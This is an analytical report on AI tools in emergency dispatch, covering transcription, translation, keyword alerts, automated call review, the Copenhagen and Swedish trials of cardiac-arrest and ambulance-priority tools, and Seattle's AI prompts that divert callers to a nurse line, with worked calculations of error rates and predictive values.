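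Silence is known to make transcription software produce words that nobody said. In *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021), an older study of counselling sessions, software that mistook silence or noise for speech sometimes transcribed words. In an emergency call, silence may mean that the caller has collapsed or is hiding from someone. A false "okay, thank you" in the transcript could make the call seem to have ended normally.

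In *Efficient VoIP Communications through LLM-based Real-Time Speech Reconstruction and Call Prioritization*, Venkateshperumal, Rafi and colleagues (2024) propose using a language model to fill gaps in speech broken up by a bad connection or panic, with similar past calls as a guide. They report 100% "conceptual precision" in their tests.

When only a few broken syllables are audible, guessing the missing words can help. But guesses based on past calls are unreliable for unusual ones, and a call-taker who sees only a complete sentence has no reason to ask the caller to repeat it. Showing the original fragments beside the reconstruction, with the guessed words marked, would keep most of the benefit of guessing.

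### Interpreters and translation software

A speech recognition error is much more dangerous on a translated call, because the text may be all that the call-taker understands. On an English call, the call-taker also hears the caller and can ignore a mistake in the transcript.

European emergency call centres have long relied on people to translate. EENA's *Multilingual Communications* (2021) lists multilingual call-takers, outside interpreting services, volunteer translators and forwarding the call to another emergency service. In Ludwigshafen, Germany, dispatchers used to look for a colleague who spoke the caller's language, which could take minutes. The control centre is now testing a computer voice that translates, according to The Decoder's *German emergency dispatchers get AI assistant to translate calls and suggest questions*.

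When a caller doesn't speak English, American centres usually add a telephone interpreter to the call and pay by the minute. LanguageLine, which sells this service, acknowledges that finding bilingual staff or connecting an interpreter can add "critical minutes" (*AI & 911 Dispatch*). The interpreter then repeats each question and answer in the other language. A two-minute conversation in English would take about five minutes if the interpreter needs a minute to join and everything is said twice.

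Translation software can start at once. CISA reports that New Orleans and other centres process calls "70% faster" with AI translation and transcription because they no longer need an outside translator, but it gives no baseline. If this means 70% less time, the five-minute call would take a minute and a half, which is less time than the same call takes in English. If it means 1.7 times the speed, which is more plausible, the call would take about three minutes.

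In NTIA's fact sheet, Fasold, the centre's director, explains that New Orleans still relies on interpreters and uses the software in the critical period before one joins. This division of work is sensible because the call-taker may learn within seconds that the call is about a fire and where it is, and the interpreter can then correct any mistakes. At that stage the centre was still planning two-way translation, so the software could help staff understand callers but not answer them.

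El Paso County, Texas, also uses AI to transcribe calls and translate for callers who don't speak English. In Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says*, Scott Calderwood, who runs the county's 911 district, says this reduces confusion and errors. The county's experience shows that a working centre can use these tools, but not how often they make errors. Calderwood gives no figures, and the district doesn't appear to have published a comparison with interpreters.

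LanguageLine warns that translation software can drop a "not", mishandle names and miss emotional cues. It also cites an analysis in *BMJ Quality & Safety* of machine-translated discharge instructions from emergency departments. Up to 66% of the sets of instructions contained an inaccuracy, and up to 6% contained an error that could cause harm. The instructions were written, so there were no speech recognition errors to add to the translation errors, as there can be on a call. But a call-taker can repeat a question to clear up a misunderstanding, which isn't possible with written instructions.

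The company stands to gain from these warnings, and human interpreters make mistakes too. A fair test would give the same recorded calls to interpreters and software, then compare which critical details each got right and how long each took. No such test on emergency calls appears to have been published.

Estimates of how many centres use automated language tools also conflict. LanguageLine cites industry research in which 93% of centres relied on human language services and under 5% used any automated interpretation or transcription. In the NENA and Carbyne survey, the figure for AI translation alone was 19%. The estimates probably conflict because the samples and questions differed.

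### Languages the software handles badly

Vendors tend to advertise the number of languages they cover. Police1 describes automatic translation from more than 30 languages, which would cover most calls in many counties but leave out many smaller languages. A recogniser may not support Haitian Creole, Wolof or Igbo at all, according to *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026). Word error rate can't capture this failure, because there is no transcript to score. A centre can measure it by counting the calls that staff had to move from the software to an interpreter.

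The software has to identify the caller's language before it can translate. In 2020 the Dortmund fire department, the German research centre DFKI and the control-room supplier eurofunk began a project that combined language detection with speech recognition and translation for 112 calls. eurofunk has since developed a translation assistant that detects the caller's language automatically (eurofunk's *eLISA*).

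Language detection is hardest between closely related forms of speech. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) tested a recogniser that first identifies which kind of Arabic a person is speaking. It identified the formal standard language almost perfectly, but only 58–74% of dialect recordings correctly. When the recogniser used its own dialect labels instead of the correct ones, the average word error rate for five dialects rose from 23.6% to 25.5%, and the rates for Egyptian and Syrian speech rose by over three percentage points.

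That adds fairly little to an error rate that was already high. Confusing two unrelated languages would do more harm, since the software might produce a fluent translation of words the caller never used. Emergency callers often begin with a few shouted words, which give the software little speech from which to identify the language. Call-takers therefore need a quick way to change the language by hand.

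Text-to-911, which lets people text a call centre, avoids speech recognition. A message in Spanish goes straight to the translation program, and the original stays on the screen for an interpreter to check. Texting can also help people who are deaf, have a speech disability or can't safely speak. But typing is slow, and the call-taker can't hear breathing, an argument or a smoke alarm in the background.

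### Summaries, keyword alerts and call reviews

#### Summaries

Nashville's centre has used AI call summaries since 2024, according to its supplier, Prepared (2024). In El Paso, Calderwood described plans for a bot that would answer non-emergency calls and write reports from them. A person would read each summary and decide what to send. Calderwood expects reports that take 15 to 20 minutes on the phone to take less than five minutes of staff time.

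Summaries save time only if staff don't have to listen to the call again, but skipping the recording makes errors easier to miss. In the test by Harrington and colleagues, about half of the substitutions produced nonsense that a reader could spot. A language model asked to summarise such a passage may leave it out or turn it into something sensible. Someone who checks only the summary would then see no sign of the error and approve it. Linking each statement in a summary to the matching moment in the recording would let staff check an address or a symptom in seconds.

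#### Keyword alerts

Software can search a live transcript for words such as "gun" and "stabbing". Nogueira (2025), on Motorola Solutions' blog, describes a call to the sheriff's office in Highlands County, Florida, in which the caller didn't know how someone had been hurt. The software picked up a person speaking Spanish in the background and flagged the translated words "knife" and "stabbing", which the dispatcher had not heard. The victim had several stab wounds. The case shows that an alert can catch something a good call-taker would miss, but a vendor has little reason to publicise false alarms.

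Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls involve a weapon, and the software flags nine of them along with 3% of the other 990 calls. It would raise about 30 false alarms, and only 23% of its alerts would be right. False alarms could come from phrases such as "flu shot" or "he doesn't have a gun", or from a recogniser that writes "gun" when the caller said "gum". A centre could reduce them by having a language model read the whole sentence, but that would not help when the recogniser had already written the wrong word.

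#### Automated quality review

After a call ends, software can check the transcript against a checklist of what the call-taker should have done. North Little Rock, Arkansas, uses Prepared's software for quality reviews, according to Prepared's *Case Studies*. CISA also describes quality-control tools that check for signs of burnout among staff. Neither Prepared nor CISA publishes figures on how often the software's results match an experienced human reviewer's.

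If a call-taker asks all 20 required questions and the software misses each one 5% of the time, the chance that it wrongly reports at least one omission is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If the errors are independent, even a miss rate of 1% would lead the software to wrongly mark down 18% of perfect calls. Call-takers with accents that the recogniser handles badly would be wrongly marked down more often than colleagues whose work is just as good. Software that reviews every call can still help supervisors find the ones worth hearing, as long as they listen to the recording before criticising anyone.

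## Do AI alerts help call-takers recognise cardiac arrest and other medical emergencies?

No trial has yet shown that AI alerts help call-takers recognise cardiac arrest. In Copenhagen, software that analysed emergency calls identified more cardiac arrests than the staff did, but showing staff its alerts made no significant difference to how many they recognised. A Swedish trial published in 2026 had a more encouraging result, but for the different task of choosing which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance.

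### Why cardiac arrest is the test case

When someone's heart stops, their chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without chest compressions and a defibrillator, according to *Race against time*, Byrsell's (2024) thesis on Swedish dispatch centres. An ambulance rarely arrives in the first few minutes, so the caller often has to start compressions, and the call-taker can explain how. But someone must first realise that the heart has stopped. Cardiac arrest also suits research because Denmark's national register of cases lets researchers check afterwards which calls involved one.

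Cardiac arrests are hard to recognise by phone, mainly because many patients keep gasping for a while. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies and found that confusion about breathing was a frequent reason for missed arrests. A caller who hears a gasp may say that the patient is breathing, and call-takers described trusting the caller's account until something contradicts it. Researchers collected phrases such as "taking the odd breath" for *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*. Some arrests also begin with a seizure, which can delay the questions about breathing. In the studies cited by *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle*, staff recognised 46% to 98% of arrests during the call.

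### How the Copenhagen software raises an alert

Copenhagen tested a system made by the Danish company Corti, whose software Seattle has also used. A speech recogniser turns both sides of the conversation into text. A second program, trained on past calls labelled as cardiac arrests or other problems, estimates the probability of an arrest from everything said so far and updates the estimate every second. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system can show a prominent message on the dispatcher's main screen.

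Suppose a woman says her husband has slid off his chair. This can also happen when someone faints, so the estimate might stay low. If she then says he won't wake up and is making a snoring noise, the estimate might pass the threshold. A lower threshold would produce the alert earlier and catch more arrests, but also cause more false alarms.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, first ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 arrests. It recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while the staff who took the calls recognised 72.5%. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the software and 54 for staff. The software recognised 117 arrests that staff missed, and missed 10 that staff recognised. In the 117 calls, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and staff had less often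 asked about consciousness.

The researchers counted an arrest as recognised if the software had identified it by the end of the call. By then the transcript could include the dispatcher's instructions for chest compressions, an obvious clue. This may partly explain why the software missed so few of the arrests that staff had recognised. It can't explain how the software recognised 117 arrests that staff had missed, which is the reason to expect an alert to help.

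### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alerts on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software flagged a suspected arrest in an eligible call, a random number determined whether staff saw the alert. Staff who saw it could ignore it or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. In the other calls, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not display it.

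The software processed 169,049 of the centre's 226,130 calls. It did not process the other quarter because the servers lacked capacity. The trial randomised 5,242 calls with alerts. The researchers removed 4,283 calls that the register did not confirm as arrests, and another 305 for reasons such as CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) already being under way. That left 654 arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
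|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Staff recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Staff gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

The main result was that recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with the alerts (P = .15). If the alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. The result is therefore consistent with a useful benefit, a small harm or no effect.

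Across all the processed calls, the software had a sensitivity of 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for staff. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls were arrests, so the expected number of alerts is

true alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = (1 − 0.974) × 167,939 ≈ 4,366

and the positive predictive value is 944 / (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%. In other words, more than four alerts in five were false. When staff suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

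The main comparison covers only arrests that the software had flagged. About 167 of the 1,110 arrests never triggered an alert, so the trial could not show whether having the software affected how staff handled those calls. Staff recognised 90.5% of the arrests without help in the trial but only 77.5% across all calls, probably because callers whose words are clear enough for the software are often clear enough for a nurse too.

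### Why the alerts changed so little

Part of the problem was that staff had little room to improve. The researchers planned for a 10-point gain, roughly the gap between software and staff in the 2014 recordings, and calculated that they needed 712 arrests. But staff already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests on their own, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. A trial would need about 3,500 arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points, which would take seven years at Copenhagen's pace.

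Staff took about as long to recognise a cardiac arrest with the alert as without it, although they could have been faster. They recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared or, when it was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Acting on every correct alert at once would have saved those 20 seconds. The spread of the recognition times suggests that the trial had enough calls to rule out an average saving of more than about 15 seconds. Staff evidently kept asking questions until they were convinced. In 22 calls, they never recognised the arrest despite a correct alert.

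Staff had reason to be cautious, because many alerts were false. It is less clear that alert fatigue, in which people stop reacting because they see too many warnings, was to blame, since the centre's staff saw only about five alerts a day between them. A better explanation may be that staff seldom learned anything from the alerts that they wouldn't have found out anyway. With alerts hidden, staff missed 32 of the analysed arrests among 2,661 flagged calls, so only about one alert in 83 concerned an arrest they would otherwise have missed.

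Following the false alerts would also have added fewer dispatches than their number suggests. Staff had already sent the full cardiac arrest response in nearly two-thirds of those calls, probably because many of the patients were seriously ill. If staff had followed every false alert in both groups, the number of ambulances sent would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. In return, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, or one for every 28 extra dispatches. Many ambulance services might accept that ratio if they had the vehicles.

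Staff may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests when the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Overall recognition did rise from 72.5% in 2014 to 77.5% in the trial, but other changes over those years could account for this. The researchers regretted not giving staff more training in how to use the alerts.

In the trial, staff who were shown alerts missed 22 arrests, but they recognised another 90 without giving CPR instructions. Some of the callers in those 90 cases couldn't reach the patient, and others may not have needed coaching. Even so, an alert that only identifies cardiac arrest doesn't help a caller who is too frightened to start compressions or can't roll the patient over.

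The result is unusual among trials of medical AI. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found that AI outperformed usual care in 30 of 39 trials. This trial was one of the other nine. Fifteen of the 39 involved endoscopy, where software can mark a suspicious patch of bowel and the doctor can look at it immediately. A dispatcher can't check an alert that quickly, because the answer has to come from a distressed caller.

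### Later work on cardiac arrest, stroke and sepsis

Research since the trial has mostly tested software on old recordings. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen one and the Swedish one on ambulance priority. Eleven others developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source. None of those 11 checked the model's calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

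Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *When the machine is wrong*, examined the Copenhagen software's errors. According to Lee and colleagues, the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier. These problems also mislead people. In the 2014 recordings, the software and staff missed the same 136 of the 918 arrests, so using both would still have left about 15% unrecognised.

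The software had a smaller lead over dispatchers in Sweden. Byrsell compared a model trained on Swedish calls with dispatchers' performance in 851 cardiac arrests. The model recognised 86% of them and dispatchers 84%. The model's median time to recognition was 72 seconds, against 94 for dispatchers, and it recognised 36% of the arrests within a minute, against 25%. In a system like this, an alert could make recognition faster but lead to very few extra arrests being recognised. The Copenhagen trial suggests that the faster recognition is hard to achieve, because staff have to trust the alert before they have heard enough to be sure themselves.

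#### Stroke

Alerts have more room to help with stroke. Treatment works best within four and a half hours, but callers may report only dizziness or confusion. The dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* found it hard to tell such symptoms from those of less urgent conditions, and felt their protocol helped little.

Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, tested a model on 344,030 calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, which handles problems that are not life-threatening. Some of the researchers worked for Corti. The model recognised 63.0% of the 757 strokes in these calls, while call-takers recognised 52.7%. When the model suspected a stroke, it was right 24.9% of the time, compared with 17.1% for call-takers. In a year,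 it recognised about 78 more strokes than call-takers did and flagged roughly 400 fewer calls. In the cardiac arrest trial, by contrast, the software was more sensitive than call-takers but raised many more false alarms.

The advantage may be smaller during a live call. The word that counted most towards a stroke prediction was "ambulance", and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to copy the call-taker's suspicion. An alert that depends on the call-taker mentioning an ambulance would come too late to be much use. The model's stroke predictions were also right less often for women (21.9%) than for men (28.1%), and call-takers had a similar gap.

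Wenstrup and colleagues' introduction cites the Copenhagen trial as evidence that live feedback can improve recognition of cardiac arrest, but the published trial found no significant benefit. The centre has since put the cardiac arrest model into daily use despite this result, according to the same paper.

*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model that combines call transcripts from Bergen's emergency centre with hospital records and prescriptions. On 2,980 calls, the model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. It recognised 9 of 14 strokes that staff had missed, and ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 calls where staff had wrongly suspected one.

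Strokes made up 23% of those calls, far more than on an ordinary day. The researchers counted 831 stroke patients in 2018 and 2019 whom the centre had assessed first, or about 416 a year among some 56,000 emergency calls. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall from about 54% to 3%, and the centre would get about 31 false alarms a day. The researchers had not yet tuned the threshold, so a usable version would probably raise fewer alarms and miss more strokes.

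Nobody appears to have tested a stroke alert in a randomised trial at a call centre. *Artificial intelligence to enhance prehospital stroke diagnosis and triage* cites a Danish projection that speech recognition could improve stroke detection by 16% and raise the use of clot-dissolving treatment by 2%. The increase in treatment is much smaller because some patients whose stroke is recognised are unsuitable for the treatment or reach hospital too late.

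#### Sepsis

There is even less evidence on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Utilising artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems*, a review of research in low- and middle-income countries, lists a South African study of 2,326 emergency calls in which software distinguished between sepsis, heart attack and cardiac arrest with 95% accuracy on calls it had not been trained on. But according to Lee and colleagues, that figure comes from a test set of 20 cases. Getting 19 out of 20 correct is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 75%.

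### Which patient should get the next ambulance?

The second randomised trial, MADLAD, dealt with how staff decide, after the calls, which patient gets an ambulance when one becomes free and two or more patients are waiting. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied this choice at two Swedish centres from 2021 to 2024. Nurses had already given all the patients a low priority for an ambulance, which limited the harm a bad recommendation could do.

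The tool used the nurses' recorded answers and notes to make four predictions for each patient:

- a: the crew's first check would find something abnormal
- b: the ambulance would drive to hospital with lights and sirens
- c: the crew would give treatment or alert the hospital
- d: the patient would enter hospital within 72 hours or die within 30 days

It combined the four probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1:1, so the risk score was proportional to

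4a + 2b + c + d

Suppose one patient has probabilities of 30%, 5%, 60% and 50%, which give a score of 2.4. Another has 20%, 10%, 70% and 60%, which give 2.3. The tool would recommend the first patient, although the second is more likely to be admitted or die. The recommendation therefore depends partly on how the designers weighted each outcome.

For a random half of the decisions, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the higher score. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses and could overrule the tool. The researchers judged each decision by the National Early Warning Score, which rates how ill patients are from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who scored highest on this scale, or if the patients' scores were tied.

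| How the choice was made | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Staff without the tool | 62.5% |
| Staff with the tool | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The tool improved about one decision in 17. That is modest, but it nearly doubled the margin by which staff beat chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was also shorter, at 96 seconds with the tool and 202 without it, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

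The main result was barely statistically significant (P = .047). The researchers estimated some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that repeating the estimation with different random numbers could make the result non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a thesis. The tool group had 660 decisions and the other group had 585, possibly because some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the tool's advice did not appear. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's overall risk of bias as high and the Copenhagen trial's as "some concerns".

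Other models for setting ambulance priority have had mixed results on past data. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* describes a Singapore model intended to reduce over-triage without increasing under-triage. According to Lee and colleagues, the model cut over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1%, but under-triage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. In Taiwan, a model for recognising severe road injuries was slightly less accurate than dispatchers (75.0% against 76.8%). Neither result shows what staff would have done with the model's advice.

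### What the trials measured about patients

Neither trial was designed to test whether AI saves lives. In Copenhagen, the main outcome was whether staff recognised the arrest. The researchers also recorded whether the patient's heart started beating again, which happened in 31.8% of cases with alerts shown and 28.9% with alerts hidden, but they did not analyse this as an outcome. The Swedish trial's main outcome was based on vital signs, and deaths counted only as part of a secondary measure that also included hospital admission and treatment by the crew. At the one centre with full data, the patient who scored highest on that secondary measure got the first ambulance in 69.6% of decisions with the tool and 63.0% without.

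A trial large enough to detect a difference in survival may be impossible for a single country. In Sweden, about 6,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and 12% survived in 2022. If a minute's delay reduces the chance of survival by about a tenth, saving 20 seconds might raise survival from 12% to 12.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a trial would need roughly 100,000 patients in each group, or more than 30 years of Swedish cases. Researchers therefore have reason to measure recognition and time to CPR instead. Neither improved in Copenhagen, so they can't be used to infer that lives were saved there.

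### Ignoring a right alert and following a wrong one

Staff can rely on software too little or too much. Relying on it too much can take the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The Copenhagen trial gives clear evidence that staff relied on the software too little, but less evidence on whether they also relied on it too much. Its results combine both groups' responses to false alerts, so they don't show whether seeing a false alert led staff to send more ambulances.

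For cardiac arrest, ignoring a correct alert usually does more harm than following a false one, although a false alert could lead a dispatcher to tell a caller to give chest compressions to someone whose heart is beating. For ambulance priority, the two errors are closer to equally harmful, because sending an ambulance to one patient makes another wait.

Staff may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, but with a sensitivity of 85%, the software misses about one arrest in seven. Staff in the Copenhagen trial had little reason to make this assumption, because the system hid about half of its alerts and often wasn't working. In daily use, a dispatcher who sees every alert might stop asking about breathing if none appears.

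The Swedish staff were more willing to accept advice. They chose the patient with the higher risk score in 80.9% of decisions when the tool showed the score, compared with 54.0% when it was hidden. The setting probably helped, because the dispatcher asked for the comparison when an ambulance was free and had to choose someone, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. The Swedish tool also couldn't raise a false alarm in the same sense, since it always recommended one of the waiting patients.

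But the Swedish staff were not good at judging when to trust the tool. The screen used red for high confidence and orange for low. The tool's recommendation was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet staff followed it in 81.7% and 80.3% of them, which was not a significant difference. If staff had followed the tool whenever it showed high confidence and made the other decisions themselves, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost the same as if they had always followed it.

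Designers could make the Copenhagen alert more useful by reducing false alarms. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the software would have to flag about 0.6% of calls that don't involve cardiac arrest, instead of 2.6%. A higher alert threshold could reduce false alarms to that level, but the software would then miss more arrests. Designers could also have the software withhold the alert when the dispatcher has already recorded a suspected arrest, so that a larger share of alerts would give staff new information.

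The alert could also show why it was triggered. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the Copenhagen software gave no explanation for its predictions. A message such as "caller reported snoring; ask about breathing again" would give a dispatcher something to check in a few seconds. An explanation might also make a wrong alert more persuasive. No trial appears to have compared alerts with and without explanations on emergency calls.

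Training can produce improvements without AI. Kirby and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 128 American dispatchers and a Norwegian study as evidence for practising on simulated calls. Byrsell compared Swedish dispatchers before and after training and a new question protocol. Recognition rose from 85% to 92% of recognisable arrests, and the share of calls with coached compressions rose from 61% to 75%. Compressions began 40 seconds sooner, at a median of 200 seconds, but the ambulance left 22 seconds later than before. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed, but the gains in coaching were much larger than those in Copenhagen.

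Centres could combine the two approaches. The dispatchers interviewed about stroke calls rarely found out whether their assessments had been right, which made it hard to learn from mistakes. Software could search each week's recordings for arrests and strokes that staff might have missed. A trainer could then check those calls against hospital records and review them with the staff who took them. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of the trainer's time instead of distracting a dispatcher during an emergency.

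## What happened when Seattle used AI to suggest which patients could wait?

Since December 2023, software from Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen alerts, has monitored every medical 911 call in Seattle and suggested which callers could speak to a nurse by phone instead of getting an ambulance straight away. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%. Nobody has published evidence on whether the extra patients could safely wait. Most residents did not know about the software until a newspaper reported on it in June 2026.

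Unlike a false alert in Copenhagen, a wrong suggestion in Seattle can leave a sick caller waiting for an ambulance.

### The first years: reviewing finished calls

Corti says its research partnership with Seattle's emergency medical service began in 2018. The Seattle Fire Department, whose dispatchers also question medical callers, signed a data-sharing agreement with the company in 2019. The agreement, quoted in the Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), describes software that would analyse voices and intonation and improve by listening to real 911 calls. Corti says it does not own the Seattle data and is not allowed to use it to train models for other customers.

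Also in 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan for sharing details with the public. Her memo became public only in November 2026, in a Seattle Times story that The Daily Chronicle carried as *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The story found that her recommendations had apparently led to almost no action.

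Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department at first used the AI only on finished calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. The memo's warning became much more relevant once the department used the software during live calls, but there is no sign that officials revisited the warning then.

### A nurse line with no time limit

The nurse line opened in February 2022, almost two years before the live prompts. Beekman describes the pressures behind it in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*. The city received 44% more low-level medical calls in 2021 than in 2017. American Medical Response (AMR), the private company that handles most of Seattle's ambulance responses, was short of staff, and the city charged it almost $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2021. AMR offered to triage callers almost for free,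 using nurses at its parent company's call centre near Dallas, Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a remote consultation, book a car to a clinic or order an ambulance.

The city changed AMR's contract at the same time. Previously, the company's ambulances had to arrive within 11½ minutes for more urgent calls and within an hour for less urgent ones, at least 90% of the time. The 2022 amendment exempted ambulances ordered by a nurse from any time standard, and AMR leaves them out of its monthly reports to the city.

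Most callers who reach a nurse still go to hospital. In 2024, 59% went by ambulance and 14% in a ride-share vehicle, according to AMR, which leaves about 27% who avoided a hospital visit. In 2025, dispatchers made about 8,000 transfers, and more than 4,600 ambulance rides were exempt from the time standards. A typical transferred patient therefore still goes by ambulance, but only after a second conversation and with no deadline for the ambulance.

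City and AMR officials defend the exemption because it lets ambulances reach critical patients before stable ones. AMR says it no longer incurs late penalties on the calls that still have a deadline, and credits the nurse line and better recruiting. That explanation is plausible, but the exemption also removed thousands of the least urgent rides, and any late arrivals among them, from the calculation.

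### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, rang 911 at 4:18 p.m. on 8 April 2022, two months after the nurse line opened. She had severe knee pain from rheumatoid arthritis and had not been able to get out of bed all day. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse, who ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours.

Hogan rang 911 four more times that day. On the fourth call she said she had congestive heart failure and asked whether it made her case more urgent. "We're not going to play that game," the dispatcher replied, and told her calling repeatedly was not appropriate. An ambulance reached her building at about 2:30 a.m., more than ten hours after her first call. She did not answer her phone. AMR logged "patient not found" three minutes after the crew arrived, and her body lay in the flat for weeks.

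It is unclear whether the wait killed her. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as probable heart disease and the date as 9 April, but records show calls from her phone to her bank and a clinic on 10 April. Her estate sued the city and AMR for wrongful death, and both denied the allegations. AMR settled in the summer of 2026, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*.

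Hogan's case should not be counted as a harm from AI. The live prompts began 20 months after her calls, and by the department's account the AI reviewed only finished calls in 2022. A person decided to transfer her. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an automated summary in its database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists Seattle's software as having contributed to delayed ambulances and a wrongful death lawsuit. The summary is labelled as AI-generated and as not representing the OECD's official views.

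Hogan's case is still relevant to the prompts because they send more people to the same nurse line. It showed that once a nurse has decided a caller can wait, the caller can report a change or add a missing fact only by redialing 911. Better selection of patients would not fix this. Hogan's nurse had not asked about her medical history, and when Hogan volunteered it, the dispatcher did not act on it. Experts told Beekman that staff should reassess patients each time they call.

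### Live prompts from December 2023

The software now monitors each medical call and shows the dispatcher a message when it classes the caller as suitable for the nurse line. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. A seriously ill caller may sound calm, but neither the department nor Corti appears to have published how much weight the software gives to tone.

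The dispatcher can accept or ignore the message, and Lombard says nobody is penalised for ignoring it. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit, told Beekman that this matters because incentives to agree with the AI would weaken human control. But staff can rely too heavily on a tool even without such incentives. In the Swedish ambulance trial, staff followed the tool's low-confidence recommendations about as often as its high-confidence ones. The department would need to compare the prompts Seattle's dispatchers followed with those they rejected to find out whether they are more discerning, but it doesn't appear to have published the number of either.

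#### From 50% to 32%

In an August 2024 press release, Corti (2024) quoted Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, as saying that "we now send over 50 percent more referrals to nurse triage lines" thanks to the company's technology and real-time prompting. In late May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the increase to 32%.

Even the lower figure may overstate the prompts' effect. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so transfers might have kept growing without them as dispatchers got used to the line. A fair estimate would compare the increase with the earlier trend, or with calls in which the software ran but showed no prompts.

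If the prompts caused the whole increase, and the 8,000 transfers in 2025 were 32% more than there would have been without them, the prompts added about 1,940 transfers that year. If the extra patients fared like those in 2024, about 1,140 of them ended up in an ambulance with no deadline, and about 520 avoided hospital. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year, or roughly $500 for each hospital visit avoided. That is probably less than the ambulance ride and emergency department visit would have cost, and part of the fee presumably pays for reviewing finished calls. So the prompts could be good value, provided the 1,140 patients came to no harm.

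The 32% rise doesn't show that dispatchers follow most of the AI's suggestions, although The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* infers that they do. If the software made 10,000 suggestions a year and dispatchers rejected 8,000, the remaining 2,000 would be enough to produce the increase.

#### Dispatchers still disagreed

Lombard said the department introduced the prompts to help dispatchers identify nurse-line calls more consistently. Some dispatchers transferred many more patients than others, and Sayre had hoped the prompts would narrow the gap. According to a report on a talk Sayre gave at a symposium in 2025, the prompts did not narrow it.

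An overall increase in transfers can widen the gap between dispatchers. If one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another 15%, and both then transfer 32% more, their rates become 6.6% and 19.8%, and the gap grows from 10 to about 13 percentage points. A caller's chance of getting an ambulance with a deadline still depends heavily on who picks up. One possible explanation is that dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed the prompts and the others ignored them. If so, the department faces a trade-off, because dispatchers' freedom to ignore the software preserves their differences but is also the software's main safeguard.

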